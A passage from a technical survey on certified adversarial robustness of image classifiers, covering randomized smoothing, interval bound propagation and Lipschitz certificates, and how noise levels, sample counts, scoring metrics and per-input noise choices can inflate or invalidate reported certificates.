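# Fragility of certified robustness to small changes in defence parameters and attack settings

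## What a robustness certificate states and how it is computed

Certified robustness is an area of machine learning in which researchers prove that small changes to an input cannot alter a classifier's answer. It grew out of a weakness in neural networks. An image classifier takes in a grid of pixel values and returns one class from a fixed list. For many trained networks, an attacker can change the pixels, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network returns a different class. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Such changes are easy to compute but rarely occur by chance, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on one family of certified networks. The attacker usually finds them by following the gradient, which shows whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel's value increases the network's error. The weakness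 has been known since about 2013 and has not been fixed. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) misled six commercial vision-language models with attack techniques that were about ten years old.

If researchers harden a network, attack it and report how much accuracy remains, the result covers only the attacks they ran. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 papers, all without proofs and all supposed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven owed their apparent strength to "obfuscated gradients": the defence made the gradient missing, random or numerically useless, so attacks that follow the gradient failed to find adversarial examples that still existed. Using substitute gradients, the researchers defeated six of the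 seven completely and one partly. They also pointed out that an attacker needs only one method that works, so a defender has to show that none can.

A strong attack can fail to find a misclassified image that exists, even against a small network with usable gradients. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example with a handwritten eight in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They ran 200 steps of a standard gradient attack from ten random starting points, allowing each pixel to move by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the network classified the image as an eight every time. An exhaustive search then found an image within the same limit that the network classified as a two. Failures of this kind led researchers to look for proofs of robustness, which do not depend on choosing the right attack.

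### The statement and its conditions

A certificate for a model f at an input x with radius ε is a proof that f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ within distance ε of x, where f(x) is the class f gives to x. Because the proof covers all these inputs, it holds even if the attacker knows every weight in the network. Li, Xie and Li (2020) therefore define the threat model in their survey, *SoK*, using only a distance measure and a maximum distance.

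A robustness certificate applies only to the model weights for which it was computed, so retraining or fine-tuning the model voids it. It also applies to only one input, such as a single photograph, so a system that offers certificates has to compute a new one for each input.

The measure of distance, or norm, matters as much as the radius. The literature mostly uses three norms. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the sizes of the changes. For an input with two coordinates, the points within a given distance form a square in ℓ∞, a circle in ℓ2 and a diamond in ℓ1. Radii in different norms are not comparable. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 allows one pixel value to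 change across its whole range, or a thousand values to change by 8/255 each. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allows every value to change by that amount at once, which on a 224 by 224 colour image is an ℓ2 distance of about 12.

A certificate's validity also depends on the arithmetic used to run the network. Most proofs apply to a network that computes with exact real numbers, but computers round, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that this difference can make a certificate false. Certificates from methods that rely on random sampling hold with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the failure probability, usually set to 0.001.

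A certificate states that a particular model, run in a particular arithmetic, returns the same class for every input within a specified radius of the original input, measured in a specified norm. If the method uses sampling, this statement can be false with probability α. A certificate doesn't establish that the class is correct, so a model can have a valid certificate for a wrong answer. To measure correctness and robustness together, researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which it has a certificate at a given radius.

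An input without a certificate may still be robust, depending on the method used. Li and colleagues distinguish complete methods, which fail to certify an input only if an adversarial example exists within the radius, from incomplete ones, which may also fail because their bounds are too loose. Complete verification of the common type of network built from ReLU units (which replace negative values by zero) is NP-complete, and in the worst case the known algorithms take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Nearly everyone who certifies large networks therefore uses an incomplete method, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true share of answers that are both correct and robust. The accuracy that survives the best known attack is an upper bound, and the gap between the two can be wide.

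### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from an ordinary one, called the base classifier. The new classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy with the base classifier, and returns the most common class. An attacker's small change has little effect because the noise is much larger than the change. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) turned this intuition into an exact ℓ2 radius, improving on looser guarantees from two earlier groups. Their procedure has four steps.

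1. Classify a small batch of noisy copies (100 in their experiments) and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Classify a fresh and much larger batch (100,000) and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound p on the probability that the base classifier returns the candidate under noise. The bound is valid with probability at least 1 − α.
4. If p is above one half, return the candidate with the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

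Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The p in the formula is the cautious bound from step 3 rather than the raw share of votes. If 90,000 of 100,000 copies vote for the candidate, the bound at α = 0.001 is roughly 0.897 and the radius drops to 0.63. Sampling also limits the radius, because the bound stays below 1 for any finite number of votes.

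The vote at x limits how much the vote can change at nearby inputs. If an attacker shifts the input by δ, the noisy copies shift with it, and the base classifier may assign some of the candidate's copies to other classes. Cohen and colleagues identified the base classifier that would lose the most from this shift, among all those that give the candidate probability p at x. Its decision boundary is a plane perpendicular to δ. After the shift, the candidate's probability under this classifier is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 length of the shift. This stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the certified radius. Because the argument already assumes the worst base classifier, nobody can certify a larger ℓ2 ball from the class probabilities alone. The argument assumes nothing else about the base classifier, so it works for a network of any size or design.

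The certificate applies to an idealised classifier that takes infinitely many votes. Because a running system can take only a finite number, Cohen and colleagues give a separate prediction procedure, which abstains when the vote is too close and has its own error probability. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, prediction with 100 votes took 0.15 seconds per image, while certification took 110 seconds.

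On ImageNet they reached a certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 37% at 1.0. Later work has raised these figures a good deal, mostly by using a generative image model to remove the noise from each copy before the base classifier processes it. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports 74% at 0.5 and 64% at 1.0. It certified only 100 randomly chosen images, against 500 in the older experiment, so sampling alone gives each of its figures a standard error of four to five points, which is far smaller than the improvement.

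### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces the single input with a box that contains every allowed input, and pushes the box through the network one layer at a time, without sampling. Under an ℓ∞ limit, each input value may move by at most ε, so every coordinate starts as an interval with centre x and half-width ε.

A linear layer computes Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b a vector of constants. The output interval has centre Wx + b and half-width |W|ε, where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W and ε stands for a vector with ε in every place. Absolute values are needed because, in the worst case, each input moves in the direction that shifts the output furthest, so the contributions add up. Activation functions such as ReLU never decrease as their input rises, so they only need to be applied to the two ends of each interval. The calculation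 then repeats at the next layer with the new centres and half-widths. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class at the output is above the highest possible score of every other class, no input in the box can change the prediction.

A toy classifier with two inputs illustrates the calculation. It outputs "A" when x₁ is larger than x₂ and "B" otherwise, so the margin in favour of A is x₁ − x₂. At the point (0.6, 0.2) the margin is 0.4. The weights are 1 and −1, so the half-width is ε + ε = 2ε, and the margin can lie anywhere between 0.4 − 2ε and 0.4 + 2ε. With ε = 0.19 the lower end is 0.02, which is positive, so the point is certified. With ε = 0.21 the lower end is −0.02, so the method does not certify the point. In this case that result is correct, because the input (0.39, 0.41) is within 0.21 of the starting point in each coordinate and the classifier outputs "B" there.

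IBP can overestimate the range of outputs in deeper networks. Suppose one layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the next layer adds the two results. The sum is 2x₁, which can move by 2ε in either direction. IBP gives each intermediate result a half-width of 2ε and their sum a half-width of 4ε, because it assumes both can reach their extremes at the same time, which they cannot. These errors accumulate from layer to layer, and on an ordinary trained network the final intervals are often too wide to certify anything.

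Gowal and colleagues addressed this problem by changing the network instead of the bound. In certified training, the loss function includes the worst-case scores that IBP computes, so training favours weights that keep the intervals narrow. IBP is fast enough for this because bounding a network takes about as much computation as running it twice. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, 67.96% of test images were either misclassified or not provably robust at ε = 8/255, down from 78.22% in earlier work. This gives a certified accuracy of about 32%, measured with a slower exact solver instead of the intervals. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, a much easier task, certified accuracy was about 92% at ε = 0.3.

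### Lipschitz certificates

A third method bounds how fast the network's output can change. If moving the input by a distance d can never change the margin by more than L times d, then L is a Lipschitz constant of the margin. The input x is certified if its margin over every other class exceeds L times ε. Once L is known, checking an input takes one run of the network and a multiplication.

Papers state the check in two forms that are easy to confuse. Murray uses a constant for the margin itself, as above. Brau and colleagues use a constant L for the whole vector of class scores, then divide by an extra factor because an attacker can lower one score while raising another. In the ℓ2 norm this factor is √2, so the certified radius is the margin divided by √2·L. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) contains an early proof of this version. The factor is 2 in the ℓ∞ norm and 1 in the ℓ1 norm.

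The toy classifier shows the effect of these factors. Its two class scores are x₁ and x₂, so the scores move exactly as far as the input does and L is 1 in every norm. The margin of 0.4 therefore gives a radius of 0.2 in ℓ∞, as IBP found, about 0.28 in ℓ2 and 0.4 in ℓ1. All three radii are exact for the same model and input, and only the norm differs. Randomized smoothing gives the same ℓ2 radius. With σ = 0.5, about 71% of noisy copies of (0.6, 0.2) keep the class "A", and 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.714) is about 0.28, before the small deduction for sampling. The agreement is expected because, after the transformation Φ⁻¹, the class probabilities of a smoothed classifier have a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ. Cohen and colleagues note that their radius also follows from this.

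For a real network, the hard part is finding L. Because a network is a chain of layers, the product of the layers' constants is a valid upper bound on the constant for the whole network. In the ℓ2 norm, a linear layer's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch any vector, and ReLU's constant is 1. An overestimate of L only shrinks the certified radius, but an underestimate can make the certificate false. Murray points out that power iteration, a common way of computing spectral norms, approaches the true value from below, so a sound certificate needs a method that approaches it from above.

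For networks trained in the usual way, the product is so large that the certified radii are close to zero. Researchers therefore build networks from layers whose constant is 1 by design, for example with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve lengths, and train them to produce large margins. This limits which architectures they can use. Standard attention layers, found in the transformers behind current language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

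The restriction lowers accuracy, though less than it used to. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled such a network to two billion parameters and reached a certified accuracy on ImageNet of 41.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) and 22.4% at a radius of 1. Its best figure on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 was 81.7%, using synthetic training images. Hedayatnia and colleagues used randomized smoothing to reach nearly three times *LipNeXt*'s certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1. Unlike a Lipschitz certificate, their guarantee has a failure probability, and it takes 10,000 votes per image instead of one pass through the network.

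### Three senses of "broken"

Researchers call a certified defence "broken" or fragile in three situations that have little in common. The following sections state which situation each result shows.

In the plainest case, the certificate is false because the running model classifies some input inside the certified radius differently from the original input. Either the proof has an error or the program does not match what the proof assumed. Murray produced such inputs by tampering with an MNIST network's weights to make its rounding errors much larger. Of 9,549 test images certified at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3, at least 24 had a neighbour within that radius that the network put in another class. The same search on the untampered network found none. For randomized smoothing, a single counterexample is weaker evidence of a fault in the proof or program, because the method allows a share α of its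 certificates to be wrong.

A certificate can also be true and still not cover an attack that falls outside its threat model. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of rotating or shifting an image. The picture looks the same to a person, but nearly every pixel value changes, and the result usually lies far outside any certified ℓ∞ or ℓ2 radius. Such an attack violates the assumption that the attacker would stay within the stated distance.

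Finally, a certified score can vary widely even when every proof behind it is valid. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in the random seed, then tried to certify 100 test images on each at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.007. The standard deviation of ordinary accuracy across the networks was only 0.057 percentage points, but the share of images certified averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

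## Noise level, sample count and scoring in randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing requires choosing a noise level σ, a number of samples n and a failure probability α. The certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p) depends directly on σ, and on n and α through the bound p. If every input uses the same values, adjusting them changes the certified score but the proofs remain valid. The proof can fail when σ differs between neighbouring inputs, and several published methods vary σ this way to raise their scores.

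### Noise level

Doubling σ would double the radius if p stayed the same, but in practice heavier noise hides more of the image, so the base classifier makes more mistakes and p falls. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, measured the net effect on CIFAR-10. At each noise level, they certified a classifier trained on images with that much noise, using 100,000 votes per image. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent.

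| ℓ2 radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.3 | 68.7 | 51.5 |
| 0.25 | 66.7 | 57.6 | 44.1 |
| 0.5 | 50.0 | 45.7 | 36.5 |
| 0.75 | 32.4 | 34.0 | 29.4 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 23.7 | 23.8 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 9.4 | 13.1 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |

At a radius of 0.5, the lightest noise gives the best score and the heaviest gives the worst, but at 1.5 the order reverses. Calling one noise level "more robust" than another therefore means little without a stated radius.

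Much of the accuracy lost under heavy noise is due to abstention. In an experiment by Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022), accuracy fell from 81.4% to 47.2% as σ rose from 0.12 to 1.0. Abstentions rose from 3.8% to 29.0% and wrong answers from 14.8% to 23.8%, so abstention accounts for about three quarters of the loss. The standard procedure abstains when it can't prove that the top class has a majority, even if every other class is far behind. Estimating the runner-up's share separately, or taking more votes, would recover some of these answers.

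The accuracy loss also varies by class. Súkeník and colleagues cite measurements by Mohapatra and colleagues in which accuracy on cats fell from 67% at σ = 0.12 to 22% at σ = 1.0, while accuracy on ships was still 68% at σ = 1.0. Smoothing shrinks classes that occupy compact, enclosed regions of the input space and expands the classes around them.

Most papers certify a network at the noise level used to train it, but the two levels can differ. Hase, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness*, trained a small CIFAR-10 network with noise of 0.5 and then certified it at a range of other levels. Lower certification noise again gave higher accuracy but smaller radii. They expect a network to work well only when the certification noise is close to the training noise.

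*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports results for a ready-made image model behind a denoiser, certified at three noise levels without retraining. Its accuracy at radius 0 was 86.6% at σ = 0.25, 73.5% at σ = 0.5 and 48.0% at σ = 1.0. At radius 1.0, it scored 28.6% with σ = 0.5 and 19.3% with σ = 1.0, whereas the noise-trained classifiers in the table did equally well at both noise levels. The comparison is loose because the networks and vote counts differ, but it suggests that heavy noise helps mainly when the base classifier has been trained for it.

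Training and certifying at different noise levels never makes a certificate false, because p comes from the classifier's votes at the certification σ. A mismatch between certification and deployment noise is more serious. If an operator certifies at σ = 0.5 but answers queries at σ = 0.25, the certificates apply to a different smoothed classifier from the one that is running.

### Number of votes and failure probability

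Sampling limits the radius that can be certified, however robust the model is. If the base classifier returns a class with probability q, all n votes go to that class with probability qⁿ. After a unanimous vote, the lower confidence bound p is the value of q at which this probability equals α, so pⁿ = α and p = α^(1/n). A unanimous vote gives the highest possible bound, so the largest possible radius is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

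With α = 0.001 and σ = 0.5, the largest radius the procedure can certify is about 1.23 with 1,000 votes, 1.60 with 10,000 and 1.91 with 100,000. An image certified at 1.9 with 100,000 votes therefore cannot reach 1.3 with 1,000, even though the model and the image are the same.

The ceiling explains the zeros in the table above. At σ = 0.25 and 100,000 votes it is 0.95, so these settings cannot certify any image at a radius of 1.0. Súkeník and colleagues illustrate the effect with a linear classifier, whose true robust radius is the distance from the input to the decision boundary. With σ = 1, the certified radius grows with that distance up to roughly 4 and then stays flat. When σ is small, the ceiling also affects inputs close to the boundary. An input at distance 1 is robust up to a radius of 1, but with σ = 0.2 and 100,000 votes its certified radius cannot exceed 0.76.

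Raising the ceiling on the certified radius by adding votes soon becomes impractical. Going from 3.8σ to 5σ takes about 24 million votes per image, and doubling the ceiling to 7.6σ takes about 5 × 10¹⁴. Changing the failure probability α has even less effect. For σ = 0.5 and 100,000 votes, raising α tenfold to 0.01 lifts the ceiling from 1.91 to 1.96, and lowering α tenfold to 0.0001 reduces the ceiling to 1.87. In practice, the only way to certify much larger radii is to raise σ and accept lower accuracy.

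The certified radius depends less on the sample count when the vote is divided. If the top class gets 90% of the votes at σ = 0.5, cutting the sample count from 100,000 to 1,000 lowers the radius only from 0.63 to a little over 0.55. Results from papers with different sample counts are therefore roughly comparable at small radii, but not near the maximum certifiable radius. All these figures assume independent Gaussian draws; a later section covers faulty or manipulated random numbers.

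### Average certified radius

Certified accuracy varies with the radius, which makes models hard to rank. Many researchers instead use the average certified radius (ACR), the mean over the test set, counting the radius as 0 for every image that the model misclassifies or abstains on. Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 papers on general-purpose smoothing from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten customised the model and claimed the best results so far, and seven of those relied on ACR alone, without better certified accuracy at every radius.

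Sun and colleagues want the field to abandon the measure. They begin with a proof about a classifier that ignores its input and always returns the most common class. On images of that class every vote agrees, so each gets the maximum radius. If there are K classes, the most common one makes up at least 1/K of the test set, and the ACR is at least (σ/K)Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). This quantity grows without limit as n grows. To push the score above any target M, it is enough to take n larger than ln α / ln Φ(MK/σ). (The paper's appendix prints this fraction upside down, which does not affect the theorem.)

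With ten classes, the theorem is not a practical concern. On CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 votes per image, the constant classifier scores about 0.19, while a model trained in the ordinary way on noisy images scores 0.56. The constant classifier would need about 5 × 10²⁹ votes per image to match that score. With two classes, the theorem does matter in practice, as a worked example in the paper shows. The example compares two models on an evenly balanced test set, with σ = 1 and α = 0.001. One model always predicts the same class, so it is right on half the inputs. The other is right on all of them, with 90% of noisy copies voting for the correct class.

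| Votes per input | ACR, constant model | ACR, model with 90% of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking reverses twice as the number of votes increases. The constant model stays ahead beyond 200 votes, and at the standard 100,000 it leads by about 1.91 to 1.26.

This happens because Φ⁻¹ rises steeply as p approaches 1. Near p = 0.5, a small increase in p raises the radius by about 2.5σ times that increase. The multiplier is about 37σ at 0.99 and 300σ at 0.999, and it passes 1,000σ close to the ceiling on p. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image therefore adds as much to the ACR as raising a hard image's radius from 0 to 0.76σ. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.45 on a hard image adds nothing, because an image has a certified radius only when p is above 0.5.

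Training methods reflect these incentives. Sun and colleagues compared plain training on noisy images with five methods designed for smoothing. On CIFAR-10, at each of three noise levels, all five raised the ACR and lowered accuracy at radius 0. The best of them, CAT-RS, raised the ACR at σ = 1.0 from 0.534 to 0.815, while accuracy fell from 51.5% to 43.2%. They also measured the size of each image's gradient, which affects how much the image changes the network's weights during training. At σ = 0.5, the gradient of an easy image (p above one half) was 0.45 times as large as that of a hard one under plain noise training, and 4.28 times as large under CAT-RS.

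To test whether neglecting hard images is enough to raise the score, they made three changes to plain noise training:

- After 60 or 70 epochs they discarded every training image with p below a threshold of 0.4 or 0.5. At σ = 1.0 this removed 42% of the training set.
- They showed the network the remaining images more often the larger their estimated radius.
- They replaced random noise with noise of the same length that they had adjusted to fool the classifier. This gives the network something to learn from even on images it almost always gets right.

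This produced the highest average certified radius (ACR) on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels, including 0.844 at σ = 1.0. The new model was less accurate than one trained with plain noise at radius 0 (42.0% against 51.5%) and 0.25 (39.4% against 44.1%), equally accurate at 0.5, and more accurate at 2.5 (16.1% against 2.3%). On ImageNet, a simplified version achieved between 85% and 97% of the ACR gain of the best earlier methods.

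Some of the three changes did more harm than others. At σ = 0.25, discarding hard images on its own raised the ACR from 0.486 to 0.515 and lowered accuracy at radius 0 by only 0.1 points. The adjusted noise on its own raised the ACR to 0.537 but lowered that accuracy by 4.6 points. The gains at large radii are real, because the certificates are valid, and somebody who needs protection at a radius of 2 is better off with the new model. Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress, but object that an average doesn't show which inputs the model handles worse as a result. They give the example of a face recognition system that scores well but never learns some people's faces.

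The researchers propose two kinds of report as a replacement. When n and α are fixed, authors should give the best certified accuracy at each radius, choosing σ freely for each. When budgets differ, authors should publish the distribution of p over the test set, measured with a large n. Readers can then work out the certified accuracy for any budget without running the model again. For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 at σ = 1.0 with only 100 votes and α = 0.01 requires p of at least 0.81. In the researchers' own model, 31.6% of test images reach that value, so that is the expected certified accuracy.

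One model counts as better than another only if, at every threshold of p from 0.5 upwards, a larger share of its images exceeds the threshold. Many pairs of models cannot be ranked this way. The model with the record ACR at σ = 0.5 is the worst of those tested for thresholds below 0.75, and plain noise training is the best between 0.5 and about 0.65. This measure makes it harder to claim a record, but it shows the trade-off between results at low and high thresholds, which the average hides.

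### Noise chosen for each input

The best noise level depends on the image as well as the radius. An image far from any decision boundary can tolerate heavy noise and gain a larger radius, while an image close to one needs light noise to be classified correctly. In *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) therefore choose σ separately for each input. Starting from the σ used in training, they estimate the radius from noisy copies of the image, adjust σ along the radius's gradient, and repeat for a number of steps. They then certify the image at the chosen σ in the usual way. This lowered σ from 0.5 to 0.368 for one image and raised it from 0.25 to 0.423 for another.

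Without retraining, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 rose from 40.1% to 47.8%, and the average certified radius (ACR) rose from 0.591 to 0.784. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at the same radius rose from 49.0% to 53.6%.

The standard theorem does not support certified radii when the defence chooses the noise width σ separately for each input, because its proof assumes the same σ at the original input x and the altered input x′. An attacker who alters the image also changes σ. The certificate computed at x applies to a classifier that uses σ(x) everywhere, but the running system uses σ(x′) at x′. Alfarra and colleagues point out this gap themselves.

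Súkeník and colleagues show with a two-dimensional example that the gap can produce false certificates. The base classifier returns class 1 inside a disc of radius 1 around the origin and class 0 everywhere else. At the point (50, 0), more noise always gives a larger certified radius, so the search keeps increasing σ. At σ = 20, only about one noisy copy in 18,000 lands in the disc, and the formula gives a certified radius of about 77. The origin is only 50 away, so the system should return class 0 there too. But when the origin is the input and the search starts at σ = 0.25, the system shrinks σ and returns class 1.

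They also proved that certification becomes impossible once σ varies by more than a small amount. In N dimensions, Gaussian noise has a length close to σ√N, with a spread of about 0.7σ. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so its noise has a length of about 55σ. Reducing σ by 5% shortens the noise by about 2.8σ, four times the spread. The smoothing theorem has to allow for a base classifier that tells the two noise levels apart from the length alone and returns a different class for each, even if the attacker has barely changed the image.

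Let σ₀ be the noise level at the original input and σ₁ a lower level at its neighbour. The neighbour cannot be certified, however close it is, if

σ₁/σ₀ < √(1 − 2√(−ln(1 − p)/N)).

For p = 0.999, a slightly sharper version of the bound gives minimum ratios of 0.908 on MNIST, 0.953 on CIFAR-10 and 0.994 on ImageNet. A similar limit applies when the neighbour's noise is higher. Certifying any distance at all requires meeting these limits, and a useful radius requires the two noise levels to be closer still. With a fixed σ of 0.5, by contrast, p = 0.999 is enough to certify a radius of about 1.5.

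The case against the per-input certificates is less direct for photographs than for the disc. Súkeník and colleagues argue that a noisy search with random steps is very unlikely to keep σ within 5% across a whole certified ball, let alone within 1%. This leaves the certificates unproved, although it does not provide a counterexample on a real image. Without a proof, the reported gains do not count as certified results.

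### Repairs and their costs

The most cautious fix is to let σ vary slowly across inputs. Súkeník and colleagues set σ according to the average distance from the input to its nearest training images, limited how fast it can change, and derived a valid certified radius for this rule. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the rule certified more images than a fixed σ at noise levels 0.12 and 0.25, mainly by easing the cap a fixed σ puts on the certified radius, but it generally did worse at 0.5. Accuracy hardly changed. Numerical problems kept them from applying the method to ImageNet.

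Alfarra and colleagues later stopped their method from issuing contradictory certificates by adding a memory that stores every certified input with its class and certified ball. If a new input falls inside a stored ball, the system gives it that ball's class. If the new input's own ball overlaps a stored ball with a different class, the system trims the new ball. In their experiments, the memory never had to change a class or trim a ball, so all the reported gains remained.

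Súkeník and colleagues raise several objections to this. The answers depend on the order in which inputs arrive, so an attacker who submits an altered image first can cause the surrounding region to be assigned to the wrong class. The memory grows with use, and two devices with separate memories can give different answers inside a ball that one of them has certified. They also argue that the guarantee no longer depends on the smoothing formula. The memory enforces whatever radius the system assigns, and the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images lie so far apart that each could be given a radius of 4 or 5 without a collision. For comparison, Alfarra and colleagues certified well under 1% of images at a radius of 2.5. The absence of collisions in the Alfarra experiments is thus weak evidence that the radii were sound.

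Another approach is to certify the choice of σ as well as the class. Hase and colleagues train a network to select σ and smooth it by taking the median of its outputs over many noisy copies. For a given distance D, this gives lower and upper limits on the σ an attacker can cause. They then certify the image at each sampled value between the limits and keep the smallest radius, capped at D. The ratio limits above do not rule this out, because they apply only to proofs that use the vote at a single noise level. The method requires a separate certification for each sampled value, and it still leaves a gap because the σ at an altered input can fall between two of those values.

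Sun and colleagues' dual smoothing closes that gap by restricting σ to a few values, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Choosing among them is an ordinary classification task, so a second smoothed classifier can make the choice and certify a radius R₁ within which σ cannot change. The usual procedure at the chosen σ then gives a radius R₂ for the class. Within R₁ the system behaves exactly like a fixed-σ classifier, so the smaller of R₁ and R₂ is a valid certificate. The method is consistent with the limits that Súkeník and colleagues proved, because it never certifies across a boundary where σ changes.

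Both steps can fail, so each gets half of the failure probability. This barely reduces the radius, which drops from 2.290 to 2.288 in one example. Certification time rises from 14.1 to 22.6 seconds per image with 10,000 votes. Training on large datasets takes a lot of computation because it requires first finding the best σ for every training image. On ImageNet, this step took 42 hours on 128 graphics processors.

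Dual smoothing recovers a modest amount of certified accuracy. With the ready-made classifier described earlier, it reached 41.3% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 and 19.9% at 1.0. The same classifier with σ fixed at 0.5 reached 49.5% and 28.6%, and it stayed ahead up to a radius of 1.5, beyond which the sampling ceiling prevents it from certifying images. At a radius of 2.0, dual smoothing certified 3.5% of images, compared with 4.9% for σ = 1.0. Results on ImageNet were similar. Fine-tuning the classifier improved dual smoothing, which then beat an earlier input-dependent method by Jeong and Shin at most radii, for example by 45.3% to 39.2% at 0.5.

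The method's main advantage is that a single system gives reasonable results at both small and large radii. An operator who knows which radius matters would do better with a fixed σ. The choice of allowed σ values also still trades certified accuracy at small radii against certified accuracy at large ones. Removing 1.0 from the list raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 41.3% to 48.4%, but left nothing certified at 1.75 or beyond.

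In *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) give every pixel its own noise level and report certified accuracy up to 182.6% higher than earlier methods at large radii. The certified region becomes an ellipsoid that is wider along pixels with more noise. The certificate is sound if the pattern of noise levels is the same for all inputs.

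Measured robustness also depends on the choice of score. The ordinary ℓ2 radius depends on the smallest noise level in the pattern, but Hong and colleagues also report a measure of volume based on the geometric mean of all the levels. For two pixels with noise multipliers of 0.5 and 2, a radius of 1 under uniform noise becomes 0.5 by the first measure and stays at 1 by the second. They state that the volume measure is not a formal guarantee, and an attacker who can choose any direction will choose the one in which the certified region is narrowest.

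The most ambitious version, called certification-wise noise, uses a network to generate the pattern from the input itself. The paper argues that this avoids the soundness problem because the noise depends only on the clean input and stays the same for every altered version of it. The theorem is correct under that assumption, but the prediction procedure does not satisfy it. The procedure generates noise from whatever input arrives, and a deployed system that receives x′ has no access to x. The disc example also applies here, because the theorem allows the network to choose wide noise at (50, 0) and narrow noise at the origin. To make the certificates apply to the running system, its designers would have to add a memory or certify the generated noise as well, and the reported gains do not account for the effect of either change.

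## Training settings in networks certified by bound propagation

With bound propagation, unlike with randomized smoothing, most of the influential settings apply during training. A verifier then checks the finished weights, and its proof does not depend on how training produced them. Poor training settings therefore cannot make a certificate false, but they change how many images the verifier can certify, often by more than the differences researchers use to rank training methods.

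### What certified training optimises

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the network gives wrong or low-confidence answers. Certified training tries to reduce the worst-case loss, the highest loss that any allowed change to the image can cause. Computing it exactly is as hard as complete verification, so training methods approximate it. The loss at a bad input found by a gradient attack is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and IBP gives an upper bound.

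Adversarial training uses only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and the networks it produces are very hard to certify. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, trained such a network on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. It correctly classified 88.7% of unaltered images and 72.4% of images under a strong attack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. A network of the same design trained with IBP correctly classified 67.5% of unaltered images, but the verifier certified 56.0% of the test images.

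IBP training loses accuracy because it has to restrict the weights severely to keep the intervals narrow. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) found in *Certified Training* that most linear and convolutional layers widen the intervals by a factor of 10 to 100. Networks trained with tighter bounds usually have lower certified accuracy, which researchers attribute to a loss that is less smooth and harder to minimise. Most recent methods keep the intervals but reduce their influence on training.

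### The main settings

The simplest setting is a weight κ between the loss on the unaltered image and the IBP loss:

κ × clean loss + (1 − κ) × IBP loss.

The original IBP method lowered κ from 1 to 0 during training, but later work often dropped the clean loss altogether. CROWN-IBP (2020) tightens the bounds at the network's output by using linear functions instead of plain intervals. A second weight, β, can gradually shift training back to the plain intervals.

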